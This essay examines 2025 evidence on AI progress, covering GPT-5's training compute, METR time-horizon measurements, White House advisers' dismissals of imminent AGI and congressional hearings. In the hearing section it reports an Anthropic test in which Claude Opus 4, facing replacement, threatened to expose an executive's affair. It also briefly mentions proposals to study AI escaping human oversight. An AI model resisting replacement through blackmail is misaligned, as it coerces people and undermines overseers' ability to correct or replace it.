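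However, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released in February. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. To keep to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

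Epoch's explanation depends on how developers divide training between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which they shape what it has learned. For reasoning models, post-training includes reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques made additional post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustrative figures, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

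OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and people have to design suitable training problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. So OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could and released that. Its total spending on research computing was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments use far more computing power than the final training run.

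If Epoch is right, GPT-5 isn't evidence that a 100-fold increase in training fails, because OpenAI didn't attempt one. GPT-4.5 is a better test of Marcus's claim. Epoch believes OpenAI probably intended it as the next full generation. Its reception was lukewarm. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded that as a disaster.

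Even so, GPT-4.5 may have been as good as the scaling laws predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay by tmychow, estimates what to expect from it using eight Llama 3 models that range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so differences between them should mostly reflect size and data rather than better methods. The essay extends the relationship between the models' computing power and benchmark scores to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training, and finds that GPT-4.5 falls on or above the line. This is one extrapolation from another company's models, so it can't settle much alone, but it fits the view that pre-training still worked as before and had become poor value compared with the alternative.

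Part of Marcus's case still holds. OpenAI had more money than almost any of its rivals, yet it had stopped relying on ever larger pre-training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone was a quick route to AGI. His opponents have to rely on post-training instead, and Epoch expected spending on it to grow rapidly for not much more than a year. That spending had grown so fast because it started so small. Once it made up a large share of the total, further increases would cost as much as increases in pre-training. Epoch forecast that OpenAI would then return to larger pre-training runs, and that its next main model would use more computing power than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good text or of problems to train on might prevent this.

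### GPT-5 against the trend

METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January 2026 METR measured it again with more tasks, 228 instead of 170, including twice as many that take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of results, in minutes, with 95 percent intervals:

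| Model | First estimate | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |

GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. If horizons double every $d$ days, the expected horizon for GPT-5 is

$$h_{\text{expected}} = h_{\text{o3}} \times 2^{113/d}$$

With the first estimates and METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the formula gives 140 minutes for GPT-5, and METR had measured 138. On the figures available in August 2025, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend that had held since 2019.

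The later measurements give a less tidy answer, because METR also calculated how quickly horizons had doubled over shorter and more recent periods:

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Expected for GPT-5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 180 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 220 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 290 minutes | 214 minutes |

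GPT-5 was therefore above the long-run trend, on the trend since 2023 and below the fastest trend. The last comparison is a little unfair to the people judging GPT-5 at the time, because METR fitted the fastest trend later, using data that included Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

All three expected values fall well within the interval for GPT-5, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. The interval also extends slightly below o3's 121 minutes. That overstates the doubt about whether GPT-5 was better, since both models attempted the same tasks and an unusual selection of tasks would have affected both scores. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 scored. METR's results also show that GPT-5 was uneven within that range. On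 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20 percent. If GPT-5's fell by the full 20 percent, it would be about 171 minutes, near the long-run expectation and still above o3's uncorrected figure.

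Epoch's index supports a similar conclusion. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. At that pace GPT-5, released 113 days after o3, would have scored about 151.7, but it scored 150. Its improvement over o3 works out to roughly nine points a year, closer to the old pace than the new one. However, the 1.7-point shortfall is weak evidence, because Epoch's interval for a single model's score can span about seven points, as it does for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored 154 in November, which put the best score back on the faster trend.

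Progress showed little sign of slowing over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI calculated from METR's first estimates that the time horizon grew 25-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with 36-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.2 months in the later period and every 6.6 months in the earlier one, which is practically the same rate. On METR's new tasks, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger, about 60-fold, because GPT-4 did worse on them and GPT-5 did better. METR did not retest GPT-3, so there is no equivalent figure for the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

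GPT-5 was less impressive when compared with its competitors. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found it level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. It improved at advanced mathematics, but in line with the trend. CSET reported that GPT-5 led two popular overall rankings, mostly by a few percentage points. These results suggest that OpenAI had lost much of its lead, which mattered to its investors, but a narrow lead is weak evidence of how fast the whole field was moving.

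Some of the improvements OpenAI emphasized were in reliability and cost. In its tests, gpt-5-thinking gave about 80 percent fewer responses with factual errors than o3 on ordinary users' questions. It also outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80 percent less text. When OpenAI removed the pictures from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model. Gains like these in reliability and cost make a model more useful but don't necessarily let it do much harder tasks.

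### Code that passed the tests and still wasn't usable

A more serious objection is that the trends may exaggerate what AI can do. Five days after GPT-5's release, METR published evidence of this from software engineering. Its researchers had been puzzled by two of their earlier results, which seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. But in METR's randomized trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster.

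METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how the researchers looked for an explanation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. These tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' automated tests, which it had not seen, 38 percent of the time, roughly what its time horizon would predict. The researchers then read 15 of its attempts and judged that a maintainer could not accept any of them as they stood.

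Four of those 15 attempts had passed the automatic tests. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such an attempt, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Such attempts are still valuable, but a benchmark that scores them as finished work overstates the AI's ability.

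METR was cautious about this result because the sample was tiny, the estimates of repair time were subjective, and the two projects had unusually high standards. The researchers also used a simple set-up that probably didn't get the best out of the model. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result doesn't measure GPT-5, although commentators came across both in the same week. A later METR study supports the general point with newer models. According to its summary, reproduced in PulseAugur's *AI code generation benchmarks may overestimate real-world usefulness*, maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests when it is written by AI systems from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

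This evidence concerns AI's level of ability more than its rate of growth. If AI always achieved half of what the tests implied, it would progress just as fast but reach each level later. METR's researchers saw the model making partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought those skills might be lagging behind but improving at a similar pace. The skills could also fall further behind, because reinforcement learning rewards what a computer can check. DeepSeek's researchers had identified the same limit in January. Forecasts of AGI depend on whether these skills keep pace, which nobody had measured in August 2025.

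METR began a second trial with newer tools that month to see how the effect on programmers was changing. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. A growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit.

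## August and September 2025: White House advisers dismiss imminent AGI

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking term for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks at the White House, soon went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Several commentators linked these statements to GPT-5's poor reception. Whether GPT-5 changed either man's mind depends on what he expected before August.

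### What Sacks and Vance expected in May

Sacks made a bold forecast in May on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He expected AI models, chips and data centers each to be "100 times more powerful in four years", by about the end of Trump's term, according to the transcript on All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the podcast's forecasts. A hundredfold gain in four years means a tenfold gain every two years. Sacks multiplied the three gains together:

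$$\underbrace{(10 \times 10)}_{\text{algorithms}} \times \underbrace{(10 \times 10)}_{\text{chips}} \times \underbrace{(10 \times 10)}_{\text{data centers}} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

At that rate each factor would double about every seven months, and their product about every ten weeks.

The multiplication is valid only if the three factors don't overlap. Sacks described the last one as "the raw compute that's available". If he meant the number of chips, that is separate from the quality of each chip. If he meant total computing power, it already includes the improvement in chips, so he counted that improvement twice and the product is only 10,000.

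Both numbers measure what goes into AI, so they are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. According to the website's summary, Sacks expected part of the gain to come as lower prices and wider use. Even if developers put all of it into a single training run, a million-fold gain would be worth at most three steps between early GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. Someone who thinks AGI is one step away and someone who thinks no number of steps would be enough could both accept Sacks's arithmetic. His forecast therefore doesn't imply a date for AGI, though it does show that he expected very rapid progress.

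Vice President JD Vance also discussed AI that month, in an interview in Rome with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked how likely AI was to cause an economic revolution while Trump was in office. Vance gave no probability. He said that new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, and claimed that there are more bank tellers today than when banks introduced cash machines. Douthat suggested that this was a slower pace of change than others were predicting, and Vance agreed.

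Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz identified in *AI #117* as *AI 2027*, one of the fastest of those predictions. Vance didn't comment on its dates, but he was clearly worried about some of the dangers. He said people could "wake up very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where nobody could assume their bank account was safe. When Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

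Mowshowitz found Vance unconvincing on jobs, especially his suggestion that self-driving technology would give truck drivers more sleep and better wages without putting many of them out of work. He was impressed that Vance took the question about a pause seriously. Vance's answers are consistent if he thought AI would transform hacking sooner than employment. He gave no timeline for AGI in these answers, so nothing he said later could count as revising one.

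### The AI Action Plan leaves out AGI

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) on 23 July, 15 days before GPT-5's release. Fortune (2025) credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing the plan. Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

The plan omits the term AGI. A week later, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the omission. Its main reasons were that AGI has no clear definition and that AI companies gain users and revenue when they make it sound imminent. CNAS wanted policy to focus on how people deploy and adopt existing AI.

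The omission does not necessarily mean that the White House expected AI progress to stall. In the plan's introduction, it predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Other parts of the plan would be useful whether AGI were near or decades away. The White House admitted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, according to the text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The plan directs agencies to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and to prepare for "a range of potential AI impact levels" on jobs.

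Two other passages fit poorly with the idea that AGI would arrive soon. The White House promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would presumably replace some of it. It also identified slow adoption by large organizations, rather than the quality of the models, as the main thing holding AI back. So before anyone except OpenAI's testers had used GPT-5, Sacks had already put his name to a document that described AI as a powerful tool people would adopt gradually.

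### Sacks's argument against a rapid take-off

In his August post, Sacks disputed the theory of a rapid take-off. He wrote that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly reach "godlike superintelligence", but that the opposite was happening. He mentioned "the latest releases of AI models" without naming GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the full post.

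His first piece of evidence was that the leading models had similar benchmark scores. This was broadly true, but it only shows how close the companies were to each other and doesn't show how fast they were all improving. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lead had changed hands many times since early 2024, while the best score rose nearly twice as fast as before. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy, even if the models differ in ability.

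Nor does close competition in 2025 rule out a large gap later. *AI 2027*, which is probably the best-known story of a rapid take-off, has a Chinese company only two months behind the American leader in August 2027. By September the story's research multiplier is 50, but it applies to only half of overall progress, which is therefore about 25 times as fast as usual:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 50 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 25.5$$

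Two months of progress at that speed equals about 51 months at the ordinary speed. The follower would be more than four years behind at today's pace, although the two companies had looked almost level shortly before. The multiplier of 50 is a guess and may be much too high. But refuting the scenario requires arguing against the multiplier, and similar benchmark scores in 2025 are not evidence for or against it.

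Sacks also observed that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". If so, no company had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025, though one still could later. A take-off in this sense depends on AI being able to do most of the work of AI research, and the theory predicts ordinary competition, including leapfrogging, before that point. *AI 2027* places the first superhuman coder in March 2027.

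METR's trial early that year was better evidence for Sacks's view. It found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. If so, AI was probably not yet speeding up AI research by much, which makes a take-off within a year or so harder to believe. But the trial tested early-2025 tools on a particular kind of project, so it couldn't show what would happen by 2027.

The post also claims that models were becoming more specialized, in personality as well as in coding and mathematics, whereas doomers had imagined one model that knew everything. But a rapid take-off needs a model that is very good at AI research, which is mostly programming and experiments, rather than one that is good at everything. A company that specialized in coding would be moving towards the ability that matters most for a take-off, even if its model were mediocre at writing poetry or comforting people.

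Sacks's last argument was that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to supply context, prompt the models heavily, check the output and repeat the process until the output was useful. This is a good reason to deny that AGI had already arrived, and it agrees with METR's finding that AI-written code could pass automated tests and still need repair. It is a weaker argument about the future, because the amount of prompting and checking was falling as models learned to do longer tasks. The point about objectives also doesn't address what many people feared. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from an AI that pursues aims its makers gave it by accident in training, without ever having to choose an objective for itself.

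Together, these observations count against an older idea that a single project might jump from modest ability to superintelligence in days or weeks with little warning. Several companies had improved their models gradually and publicly for years, and DeepSeek had shown how quickly a follower could reproduce a leader's methods. Anyone who had expected one secretive project to pull away from the rest by 2025 should have become less confident. The observations are much weaker evidence against forecasts for 2027 or 2030, since those years hadn't arrived yet.

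### What Sacks conceded and what he wanted

Sacks was more careful than the phrase "Doomer narratives were wrong" suggests. He wrote that he didn't mean to deny the progress and saw "strong improvement" in quality, ease of use and value for money. He also warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* put near the top. These statements are consistent with his forecast from May, because chips, data centers and algorithms could all be on course for a hundredfold gain while five companies stayed level with one another.

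Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" mainly because of who controlled AI. Five American companies were competing to build the best models, so none had a monopoly. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance between a dominant company and the government, which would use AI for censorship and control. He expected open-source models to help prevent this, since he estimated that they offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He admitted that the market might still shrink to a few companies "once the investment super-cycle ends". Most of these hopes and concerns did not depend on how soon AGI would arrive.

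Sacks's only direct comment on AGI was that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". "Overhyped" is even vaguer than "imminent", because something can be overhyped and still arrive next year. On jobs, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas as early evidence against Sacks. Layoffs had jumped by 140 percent in July, and nearly half had some connection with AI and "technological updates". That category is too broad to show how many people lost their jobs to AI. Sacks's view of jobs was not a response to GPT-5, since he had already signed the promise about AI complementing workers in July.

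### Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been disproven

Krishnan made a stronger claim than Sacks in a single sentence on X. He wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised to write about it separately, but didn't define "imminent" or say what had disproven the idea.

Krishnan wrote the remark in 2025 in reaction to that summer's models, and critics were already quoting and answering it by early September. A news aggregator later wrongly attached it to a 2026 interview, which makes it look like a judgment he made as he left the White House, after another year of stronger models. He announced his departure in June 2026 and, The Jerusalem Post reported, gave no reason.

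Krishnan made a policy judgment, that the expectation of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction, and a claim about the evidence, that it was "now effectively proven wrong." The expectation could have been harmful even if it was correct, for example by leading the government to neglect problems that AI was already causing, and it could have been wrong without doing harm. The word "now" implies that something had recently settled whether it was correct.

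It is hard to think of anything in August 2025 that could have settled it. Suppose someone had given AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4. To update on new evidence $E$, they would multiply those odds by how much more or less likely the evidence was if AGI was coming by then:

$$\frac{P(\text{AGI} \mid E)}{P(\text{no AGI} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{no AGI})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{AGI})}{P(E \mid \text{no AGI})}$$

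If a release as modest as GPT-5 was half as likely in a world where AGI was that close, the odds fall to 1 to 8 and the probability to about 11 percent. The release would have to be about 25 times less likely in that world to reduce the probability to 1 percent, which might deserve the word "proven". GPT-5 was much weaker evidence than that, because its time horizon was close to the trend that people with short timelines had been using. OpenAI also had better models that it hadn't released. In the week after the launch, Transformer reported that an OpenAI system had scored high enough for a gold medal in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest.

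The claim is more reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. GPT-5 gave a fair idea of what OpenAI could offer customers that summer, and it was not close to AGI. But on this reading, Krishnan had disproven a view that few forecasters held, since few had expected AGI by early 2026. Even Gary Marcus, who wrote in the New York Times that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, thought it was probably about eight to 15 years away. That timeline is compatible with what Krishnan wrote, and it is short enough for a government to start preparing.

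Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that summer that it makes little practical difference whether someone's median date for AGI is six years away or 15. He thought that raising the probability of very rapid change within three years from, say, 20 to 50 percent should greatly affect what people do. By that standard, Krishnan was discussing the right period, but calling imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" implies that its probability was close to zero, and he gave no argument for a figure that low.

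### A race for market share

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that Krishnan told a Politico conference on 16 September that the United States was racing China to get the world to use the American "stack", meaning American chips, models and the software that runs on them, instead of the Chinese equivalents. "The metric is market share," he said at another conference the next day, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*.

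A government that expected AGI soon would care most about who had the best model and the most computing power, because whoever built AGI first might gain an advantage that made earlier sales irrelevant. If it expected AI to improve gradually for decades, it would have more reason to win customers early and keep them. Krishnan's choice of market share as the metric fits an expectation of gradual progress, but it doesn't prove that he held one, because a government might want customers for their own sake or for influence over other countries. GPT-5 didn't prompt the idea either, since the White House had already predicted in July that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards.

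The metric would also be hard to measure. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens models process for their users, but Axios pointed out that this would be very difficult for Chinese models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them privately, so neither DeepSeek nor the US government can count the tokens those copies produce.

Positions on selling chips to China can depend heavily on unstated assumptions about when the most important AI models will arrive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued at the same Axios event that the sales defeat their own purpose, because even older American chips help Chinese companies build better models. Krishnan replied that the sales slow the development of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by taking revenue away from it. He stressed at the Politico event that the administration was allowing only older and weaker chips, in limited numbers.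 Both arguments could be sound. If the most important models were going to arrive within two or three years, China's extra computing power would matter more than Huawei's long-term prospects. If they were 20 years off, weakening Huawei might be worth a temporary improvement in Chinese models.

Krishnan also compared AI with the internet in the 1990s and called this an "early era", in which heavy regulation could stifle innovation. He wanted enough data centers and energy to train increasingly large models, so he evidently still thought larger models were worth training after GPT-5. He thought the United States could build "an insurmountable lead", which suggests he didn't believe AI progress had stalled, since rivals could easily catch up if it had.

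### How critics and supporters replied

Transformer worried that GPT-5 had given "people like Sacks" a "false sense of security". Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing better models step by step gives institutions time to adjust. Transformer thought this had largely worked for GPT-4, o1 and o3, each of which had made policymakers take AI more seriously. But a botched release could make preparations for transformative AI seem less urgent, even though METR's measurements showed that progress had continued.

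This is a good account of how officials could come to underestimate AI, but it is a little unfair to Sacks, who had acknowledged strong progress and only denied that it was leading to a catastrophe. Transformer also inferred from the trend that officials should be worried, but the trend alone doesn't show how close AGI is. The same issue included METR's warning that benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

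Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* compared the reaction with the one in January. He thought that people had greatly overestimated R1 and were now making the same mistakes about GPT-5 in the opposite direction:

| | R1 in January | GPT-5 in August |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The $6 million figure made R1 seem cheaper than it was | People assumed that OpenAI had used far more computing power than it had |
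| First impressions | A clean app showed users the model's reasoning | A faulty router, tight limits and missing older models annoyed users |
| Quality | An unfamiliar style made the model seem better than it was | Many people judged the fast model and ignored the reasoning model |
| Timing | It came out at an ideal moment for attracting attention | Earlier releases had already got the credit for most of the improvement |
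| Investors | They panicked | They shrugged it off |

Most of the comparison describes public opinion well, but Mowshowitz's evidence for what Washington thought is weaker. He quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy and had noticed that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. He also quoted the Financial Times, in which unnamed analysts claimed that Washington no longer saw AGI as a risk and had turned to promoting American chips and models. Mowshowitz rejected that explanation because the administration had already been promoting them for months.

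The comparison also applies less well to officials. There was no sign in January that DeepSeek had made Trump or Sacks expect AGI sooner, so GPT-5 can't have reversed such a change. Mowshowitz himself thought Sacks was repeating what he had said since joining the administration.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August, did not share Krishnan's reading of the evidence. Mowshowitz reported that Ball considered the improvement in frontier models between April 2024 and April 2025 bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and thought that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". Ball no longer spoke for the administration. His view doesn't contradict Sacks, who had not alleged a slowdown.

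The best-known supporter of Sacks's post was Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios for AI, whether destructive or utopian, and he found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. His view didn't rest on the general disappointment with the model, but his short note doesn't explain why GPT-5 made a rapid take-off less likely.

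Cowen expected AI to surpass human intelligence. In an essay that Mowshowitz had discussed in May, Cowen and Avital Balwit wrote that people would "all be ranked below some other entity on intelligence". He could write the headline "David Sacks is correct" without predicting that AGI was far away, because rejecting a sudden catastrophe or a sudden utopia leaves open whether AI will overtake people.

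### Whether any of them revised a claim

To decide whether these men changed their minds, we can compare what each said before and after GPT-5 about the date of AGI, the speed of progress after it, and who was ahead:

| | Date of AGI | Speed of take-off | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | No date in May; "overhyped" in August | No position in May or July; rejected a rapid take-off in August | Praised close competition between American companies in August |
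| Krishnan | No earlier date; rejected "imminent" AGI after GPT-5 | No clear position | In September, saw a chance of an "insurmountable" American lead |
| Vance | No date in May | Expected slow economic change in May | In July, thought America was ahead but warned against complacency |

Sacks came closest to revising his expectations about speed. He may have thought a rapid take-off more plausible before the summer, and seeing several companies release similar models may have persuaded him otherwise. But neither his forecast of a million-fold gain nor the Action Plan included a position on take-off, so the view in his August post didn't replace an earlier one on record. His comments on who was ahead were about American companies, so they don't conflict with his estimate that the United States led China by three to six months.

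Krishnan's "now" suggests that he had become more confident that AGI wasn't imminent, but he had also called the idea a harmful distraction, so he doesn't seem to have believed it recently. Without an earlier forecast from him, we can't tell how much his estimate changed. Vance stayed out of the argument over GPT-5. Fortune reported that he was still talking about America's lead in hardware and software at the launch of the Action Plan. None of the three can be shown to have revised a claim about when AGI would arrive, how fast AI would progress or who was leading.

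## June to December 2025: legislators and governments outside the White House

Members of Congress, British ministers and the European Commission watched the launch of GPT-5, as Sacks and Krishnan did. Several of them had talked about human-level AI in the months before. If GPT-5 was strong evidence that AGI was further off than people had thought, at least some of these officials should have lowered their expectations that autumn.

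Legislators and governments outside the White House are an imperfect comparison group. A legislator in the minority party can gain attention by warning of danger, whereas a White House adviser has a policy to defend, so the two might react differently to the same evidence. Legislatures are also slow. Krishnan could react to the summer's models in a single sentence on X, but a bill introduced in September may reflect months of drafting, and its sponsors' opinion of GPT-5 may not have affected its text.

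### The House China committee in June

On 25 June, six weeks before GPT-5's launch, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had investigated DeepSeek, held a hearing on why America should lead in AI. John Moolenaar, the chairman, opened by comparing AI to the space race and the Cold War, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). His opening statement was about chips, theft and Chinese censorship, and didn't mention AGI.

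Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of people fighting a rogue army of machines and told his colleagues that the army was a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". This definition requires independence as well as the usual ability, so a system that matched people at every task but always waited for instructions would not qualify. He claimed that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He wanted developers to hold back any AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe.

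Krishnamoorthi evidently thought AGI was close enough to be worth a bill, but neither he nor the other members whose questions attracted attention gave a date. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a government that lost control of its AI "could give rise to an independent AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence] actor". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that she included the American government in the question. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, came closest to giving a date, saying that AI systems would "soon" be able to carry out their own research and development. A rapid take-off depends on this ability, so Moran was taking seriously the theory that Sacks would reject in August.

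Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, was worried about an Anthropic experiment that Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had described to the committee. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, a job as an assistant at a fictional firm. They let it read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it with a new system and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world, though other companies' models had done similar things in tests.

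Dunn was worried about a model that already existed. His worry would be just as reasonable if AGI were 20 years away, so a disappointing launch in August gave him no reason to drop it. The same applies to much of what frightened the committee. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", but they may have been scared by what AI does now as well as by what it might do later.

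### Where the dates came from

Clark, who worked for the developer Anthropic, gave the clearest date at the hearing. He told the committee that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data center, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He was firmer when Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, asked him about a ban on state AI laws. Clark said Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, and argued that Congress therefore needed a federal framework quickly.

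"Could be buildable" leaves more room for delay than "is when we expect," and the members heard Clark say both within about an hour. He knew more than they did about what Anthropic was building, but the company also sold AI and wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, and predicting a near date helped it pursue both interests. The committee had no independent estimate to compare with his.

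Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, was more cautious before Congress than he had been elsewhere. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published on 31 May, Beall (2025) said America had "perhaps" three years, or 1,000 days, before it faced an irreversible choice about AGI. He thought many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon or discounted the possibility. At the hearing less than four weeks later, he said that nobody knew "on what timelines capabilities like AGI might arrive", and attributed the idea that they might come early to a "San Francisco consensus". He may have chosen different words for AI researchers and legislators without changing his mind.

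He told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Someone who cared mainly about the race with China could find GPT-5 disappointing and still want the same policies.

The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defense think tank, said it was difficult and perhaps impossible to predict how AI would develop. A member who agreed with him would have had little to revise in August, because one new model that is slightly better or worse than expected barely changes a wide range of possible dates.

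Transformer wrote that the hearing showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". It also noted that Congress had gone through a similar awakening in the spring of 2023, and that Congress still seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which is hard to reconcile with great alarm. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the following week to remove that provision. The vote doesn't show how many senators expected AGI, because they opposed the provision for many reasons, and several objected on behalf of the states.

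### Congress after the launch

Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran and Dunn gave no dates for AGI in June, so their later statements could show at most whether they still thought the subject urgent. Even that is hard to judge, because members remember the hearing for different reasons. André Carson, a Democrat from Indiana, had asked about propaganda and deepfakes. In his opening statement at a 2026 hearing of the same committee, he cited the June hearing as proof that the stakes of competition with China "could not be higher". His view of the rivalry had not changed, and it had never depended on a forecast of AGI.

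Legislation is better evidence of what Congress as a whole was prepared to take seriously. On 29 September, seven weeks after GPT-5's release, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a program at the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons. The bill would bar developers from releasing such a system without taking part and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Beall had asked the House committee in June for a classified program to measure the same two risks.

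The bill would have the department study how likely AI systems are to reach superintelligence or escape human oversight, and draw up options for the government, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, as AI that could work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking, and potentially change itself in ways that get around human control.

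Neither senator seems to have concluded from GPT-5 that these possibilities were too remote to plan for, but they may not have raised their expectations either. In September 2023 they had published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI models, and the 2025 bill continued that campaign. The bill contains no forecast, and a senator could support every clause of it whether they expected superintelligence in 2027 or gave it a 5 percent chance within ten years.

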